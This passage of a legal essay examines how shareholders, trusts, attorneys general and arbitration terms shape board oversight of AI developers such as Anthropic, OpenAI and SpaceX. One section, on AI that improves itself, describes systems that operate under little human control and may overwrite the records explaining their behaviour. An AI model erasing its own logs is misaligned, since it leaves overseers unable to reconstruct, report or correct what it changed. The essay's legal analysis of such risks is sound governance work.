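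California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so promises that used to be voluntary are now legally binding. Directors who knowingly let the company ignore its framework would resemble Massey's directors more than SolarWinds's. The small size of the penalty, at most $1 million per violation, would not be a defence in Delaware. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in 2027.

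This duty is only as strict as the framework, though. A developer can promise little, and it can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the change. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks whatever they have promised. But it leaves them a lot of room to decide how, so it would be hard to accuse directors who made some effort of knowingly breaking it.

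Suppose the head of safety at the invented developer had objected before it released the model without running the cyberattack test in its framework. The shareholders' chances against the directors would depend on what the board did.

| What happened at the developer | Likely result of an oversight claim |
|---|---|
| The board had a safety committee that received regular reports, but the chief executive kept the objection from it. | Weak against the directors, stronger against the chief executive. |
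| The board had never set up any way to hear about safety. | A reasonable chance, as in the Blue Bell case. |
| The board heard the objection and let the release go ahead without the test. | Strong, because the directors knowingly let the company break California law. |
| The board first rewrote the framework to allow testing after release, and published the change. | Weak, because the company followed its framework and the rest was a business decision. |

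The hospitals' patients would have been in the same danger whether the board broke the framework or rewrote it. If the shareholders won, the directors could repay only a small fraction of the $60 billion that the attack cost the company. A settlement as large as the $237.5 million one in the first Boeing suit would cover 0.4 percent of it.

SB 53 may also help shareholders find evidence. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks, and must share the reports and the company's responses with directors and officers every quarter. Delaware limited shareholders' access to company records in 2025, but they can still ask for material that directors received for a board meeting. An employee's warning that would once have stayed in a chat message may now appear in a document that a shareholder can demand.

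### AI that improves itself

Developers increasingly use AI to build better AI, and Stanford Law School argues that boards pursuing this are already exposed to claims that they failed in their oversight. The argument concerns systems that, under little human control, make lasting changes to how they improve, with each round helping the next. Such a system may overwrite the records that would explain its behaviour. If managers cannot reconstruct what changed, they cannot report it to the board, and directors who approved the system without asking for those records have arguably given up on oversight.

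The article adds that companies deliberately leave out logs and human approvals to save money, which makes bad faith easier to allege. This is the weakest step in its argument, because directors routinely decide how much to spend on controls, and the judge in the SolarWinds case treated that as business judgement. A decision to spend less becomes disloyal if the directors know that the law requires the controls, or if they make no effort to hear about the danger.

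The article partly concedes the point in its advice to company lawyers, which is to present the control of self-improving AI to the board as a legal obligation rather than an ordinary business risk. A shareholder would have the strongest case if advisers had told the directors that a design would make the system impossible to monitor, and the directors had gone ahead without demanding controls. A board that nobody briefed may have governed badly, but it is much harder to accuse of bad faith. A nervous lawyer might therefore conclude that it is safer not to brief the board, although a board that hears nothing at all risks a suit like the one against Blue Bell's directors.

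Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, thinks AI does not change the legal standard. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he writes mostly about companies that use AI to monitor their own compliance. A board cannot consciously ignore a warning that the system never produced, and some errors are inevitable. But Matera counts signs that the monitoring itself is failing as red flags, such as fewer alerts at a time when regulators and whistleblowers are complaining more.

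By that reasoning, the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests would not have supported a claim while it lasted, because nobody had noticed it. A second gap would be harder for the directors to defend if they had heard about the first and never asked whether the other filters worked. People who bought shares in the November offering could not sue over the first gap anyway, because they did not own shares during it.

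Anthropic's directors cannot claim ignorance of self-improving AI in general, because a majority of them had to sign the registration statement, in which the company said it had met a threshold for AI that speeds up research. But the company had set that threshold itself, measured its progress, let METR read a private version of its report and published its conclusion. A judge would probably see this as working oversight. Zurn's ruling on the MAX 9 blowout suggests that shareholders would have to find a report warning the directors about the particular failure that followed, such as a safeguard that had stopped working, and not just about the technology's dangers.

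Executives may be easier to accuse than directors. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas. A head of research who learned that a system was erasing its logs, and told nobody, could be personally liable. The directors would still decide whether the company should sue that person, unless a shareholder could show that at least half of them could not decide fairly.

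### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a kind of for-profit company that Delaware has allowed since 2013. Sections 362 and 365 of the state's corporation law require directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. In Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the named benefit is responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity.

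An ordinary company's directors can spend money on safety if they think it will eventually pay off. They have less freedom to give up profit permanently. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled that the founders of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, could not justify a measure aimed at a minority shareholder by saying they ran the company for the community rather than for profit. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Gadinis thinks Musk's offer was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

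The people whose interests directors are supposed to consider cannot enforce the balancing requirement. Under Section 365, their interest in the company's conduct or its public benefit does not create any duty to them on the part of the directors. If Anthropic's directors failed to consider hospital patients, the patients could not sue the directors for that, but they could still bring ordinary claims for their injuries.

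Shareholders can sue, but the law protects directors well. Directors meet their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and if some person of sound business judgement would approve it. Owning shares does not alone make a director interested. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to strike the required balance has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, so the company can excuse that director from paying damages. Even a shareholder who won would usually get a court order and no money.

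Section 367 also requires the shareholders bringing such a case to own together at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2 percent or $2 million worth. The $2 million threshold came to 24,097 shares at Anthropic's offering price of $83. A pension fund could easily meet it, but few individuals could alone. OpenAI is not listed, so its shareholders need the full 2 percent, which was worth $10 billion at the company's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. If OpenAI goes public in 2027 as planned, the threshold will drop to $2 million.

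A smaller shareholder could avoid the threshold by bringing an ordinary oversight claim, if the company had broken a law. But few investors would want to sue over the balance to make a company earn less. They are more likely to complain that the directors gave up too much profit, and the same protections would defeat that complaint. So the law is more useful to directors who want to be careful than to anyone trying to restrain directors who don't want to be. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the law modestly, as giving the board "legal latitude".

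Public benefit corporations must also report to their shareholders at least every two years on how they have promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people they affect. Section 366 requires the report to include objective facts, but the company doesn't have to publish it or have anyone check it unless its own rules require that.

A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote for this, but since 2020 the ordinary procedure for changing a charter has been enough. Musk's AI company, xAI, dropped its public benefit status in Nevada in 2024, before it became part of SpaceX. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

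### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic adds to the standard form a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special share that lets it elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) describes this as the company's main innovation and explains that the trustees' power was to grow over time. By October 2026 they could fill four of the seven board seats, although one was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

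The founders gained more power when the company listed. A company they control received a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic told investors that the trust's directors would be a majority of the board. Ortutay explains that the trustees elect three directors and the other shareholders, in effect the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must approve that director's appointment or removal.

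The trust therefore cannot be sure of a majority in a dispute with the founders. Gadinis pointed out that it also has no say in the everyday decisions of the directors it elects and can only replace them, which is cumbersome. Mowshowitz notes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Employees vote through a special class of shares, which they lose if they join a competitor, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

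Ordinary shareholders have little power in either arrangement. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic warned they may find it difficult to replace the directors and managers. Lawsuits therefore matter more to them, but the trust could make suing harder too. To sue on the company's behalf without asking the board, a shareholder would have to show that at least four of the seven directors could not decide fairly. Directors chosen by independent trustees will seldom look beholden to the founders, so the trust, which is meant to protect the company's mission, also gives the founders some protection from suits.

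The trust's duties are just as hard for outsiders to enforce. Under its original 2023 terms, only the company and groups of shareholders that had held a large enough stake for long enough could sue over them. The trust agreement was not public until the listing. Rijo reports that Anthropic filed it with the registration statement, along with the charter, the bylaws and an agreement with the founders.

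### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI reorganised its business, which a nonprofit controlled, as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted several conditions.

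One condition is stricter than anything in the Delaware statute: on questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people at most work) benefits all of humanity. A committee of the foundation can also stop the company from releasing a model.

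A shareholder has little reason to enforce a duty to ignore shareholders' profits, and a user of ChatGPT has no right to enforce it. The attorneys general could, because they have authority over the foundation as a charity and made agreements with OpenAI, and they don't need $2 million worth of shares to sue. This gives the public a representative it lacks at Anthropic, where no charity controls the company. But enforcement then depends on two elected officials taking an interest in what a developer tests before it releases a model.

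### Arbitration instead of a class action

Companies can also try to keep shareholders out of court. In September 2025 the SEC made this easier by changing its position on terms that require investors to use arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute, usually confidentially and with very limited rights of appeal.

The SEC's staff had discouraged such terms for years. A company selling shares needs the SEC's help if it wants its registration statement to take effect on a particular day. In 2012 the private equity firm Carlyle dropped an arbitration clause from its planned offering after the staff objected and several senators complained. Under the new policy, an arbitration clause no longer affects whether the SEC gives that help. The commission did not endorse such clauses, and it left open whether state law allows them.

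Its reasoning rests on the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which requires courts to enforce agreements to arbitrate unless Congress has said otherwise. The Supreme Court applied the act to securities claims between brokers and their customers in the 1980s. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), restaurants and shops wanted to bring an antitrust class action over card fees, but their contracts required each to arbitrate alone. The economic evidence would have cost several hundred thousand dollars or more, and no single merchant could recover more than $38,549. The Court enforced the contracts, reasoning that a right to pursue a claim does not guarantee that pursuing it will be worthwhile. Simpson Thacher (2025), a law firm, reports that SEC Chairman Paul Atkins called the law clear "since at least 2013" and the policy "at least a decade too late".

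Most investors would face a worse version of the restaurants' problem. In the skipped-test example, the shares fell $4 when the newspaper published the email. Suppose that proving the claim in arbitration costs $500,000 for lawyers and an economist. An investor would need to have bought 125,000 shares, for $12.5 million, to break even. Someone with 50 shares would give up a $200 claim that they could never have pursued alone but might have collected through a class action. Large funds could still bring their own claims, as some did against Boeing.

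### SpaceX and Texas

SpaceX was the first frontier developer to use the new policy. It moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla. Its terms send shareholders' disputes to arbitration or to the Texas Business Court, whose judges the governor appoints for two-year terms, and they prohibit class actions.

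Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* calls this combination novel and untested, and reports that lawyers are certain someone will challenge it. One question is whether people who buy shares on an exchange have agreed to the company's bylaws. Courts often describe bylaws as a contract between a company and its shareholders, but the merchants in *Italian Colors* had at least signed up for American Express. The 1933 and 1934 acts also forbid investors to waive the acts' protections. The Supreme Court has held that agreeing to arbitrate does not by itself waive them, but that case involved a customer's dispute with a broker, not a class action against a public company.

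Winning could also backfire on SpaceX, because it might then face an impractical number of separate arbitrations, according to the lawyers who spoke to Law360. In 2020, a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with about 5,000 couriers, as its own contracts required, and it owed more than $9 million in fees before any hearing began. Investors' lawyers would need to find shareholders one by one, but they may find plenty at a company that has millions.

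Texas law also makes it hard to sue SpaceX's directors on the company's behalf. In May 2025 the state let listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3 percent of the shares, for shareholders bringing these derivative suits. SpaceX was worth about $1.75 trillion when it went public, so a 3 percent minimum would have been $52.5 billion. That is more than a sixth of the New York State pension fund, which is among the largest in the country and was one of the lead plaintiffs in the first Boeing suit. Shareholders can combine their stakes, but SpaceX raised less in its offering than Anthropic's record $81 billion. To reach $52.5 billion with newly sold shares, holders of more than 64 percent of them would have had to join the suit.

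By comparison, Delaware requires a shareholder to hold $2 million in stock, about 1/26,000 as much, to enforce the duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance interests.

In Texas, a shareholder who met the threshold would still have to ask the board to sue first, even if asking were pointless. A court must dismiss the suit if independent directors reject it in good faith after a reasonable inquiry. The 2025 law also requires proof of fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. A knowing breach of SB 53 might still qualify, since SpaceX's AI business operates in California. But it would be much harder to bring the complaint that worked against Blue Bell, that directors never set up a way to hear about the main danger.

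### Whether closing the courts is a bad thing

The best argument for these terms is that class actions mostly move money from some shareholders to others, while lawyers take a share. Hal Scott, a Harvard law professor, has argued for years that such suits waste shareholders' money and discourage companies from listing. Atkins has also made it a priority to persuade more companies to go public. In 2018 Scott, as trustee of a family trust, proposed that Johnson & Johnson's shareholders vote on an arbitration bylaw. The company left the proposal off the ballot, and the SEC's staff accepted that after New Jersey's attorney general said the bylaw would break state law.

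Supporters of ownership thresholds add that a shareholder with a handful of shares has no real interest in the company's recovery, and that lawyers often choose the shareholder. The English judge raised a similar doubt about ClientEarth's 27 shares in Shell. A threshold of about $1 million would answer that doubt, but at a company as large as SpaceX, a 3 percent threshold shuts out nearly everyone except the founder and a few early backers, who are the people least likely to sue.

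Critics say the terms remove a check on managers at companies whose founders already control the vote. Ann Lipton, a law professor, thinks the terms together may drastically reduce shareholders' practical ability to sue as a group, according to The D&O Diary's *SpaceX's IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions* (2026). Simpson Thacher reports the objection that the SEC's policy would move cases out of federal courts and undermine class suits. Caroline Crenshaw, the only Democrat on the commission at the time, voted against the policy.

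The main loss for people outside the company would probably be information. Someone injured by a SpaceX model never agreed to the bylaws and could still sue in court, and the SEC and state attorneys general could still bring cases. But evidence in an arbitration normally stays private, so a document like the chief executive's email in the invented example might never reach a newspaper through an investor's case. An arbitrator's decision sets no precedent, so other developers would learn little about which safety claims they have to back up.

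### What Delaware companies can do

Anthropic could not simply copy SpaceX's terms. Since 2015 Delaware has barred companies from using their charters or bylaws to keep claims about directors' duties out of its courts. In 2025 it extended this rule to other claims that shareholders bring over the company's business, so shareholders must be able to bring those in at least one court in the state. Many lawyers think the new rule bans compulsory arbitration of securities claims, although a company could argue that federal arbitration law overrides it. Delaware companies may still choose among courts, and in 2020 the state's Supreme Court allowed them to require that claims under the Securities Act of 1933 be brought in federal court. Many do.

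A Delaware developer that wanted stronger protection could move to Texas. The Delaware Supreme Court made leaving easier in 2025, when it allowed TripAdvisor's controlling shareholder to move the travel company to Nevada without first proving that the move was fair to the other shareholders. At Anthropic, the board would have to approve a move before the founders could use their 50.1 percent to pass it. Unless the trust has a separate veto, the three directors it elects outright could block the move only with the vote of the seventh director, whose appointment requires the consent of the committee that the founders are expected to control.
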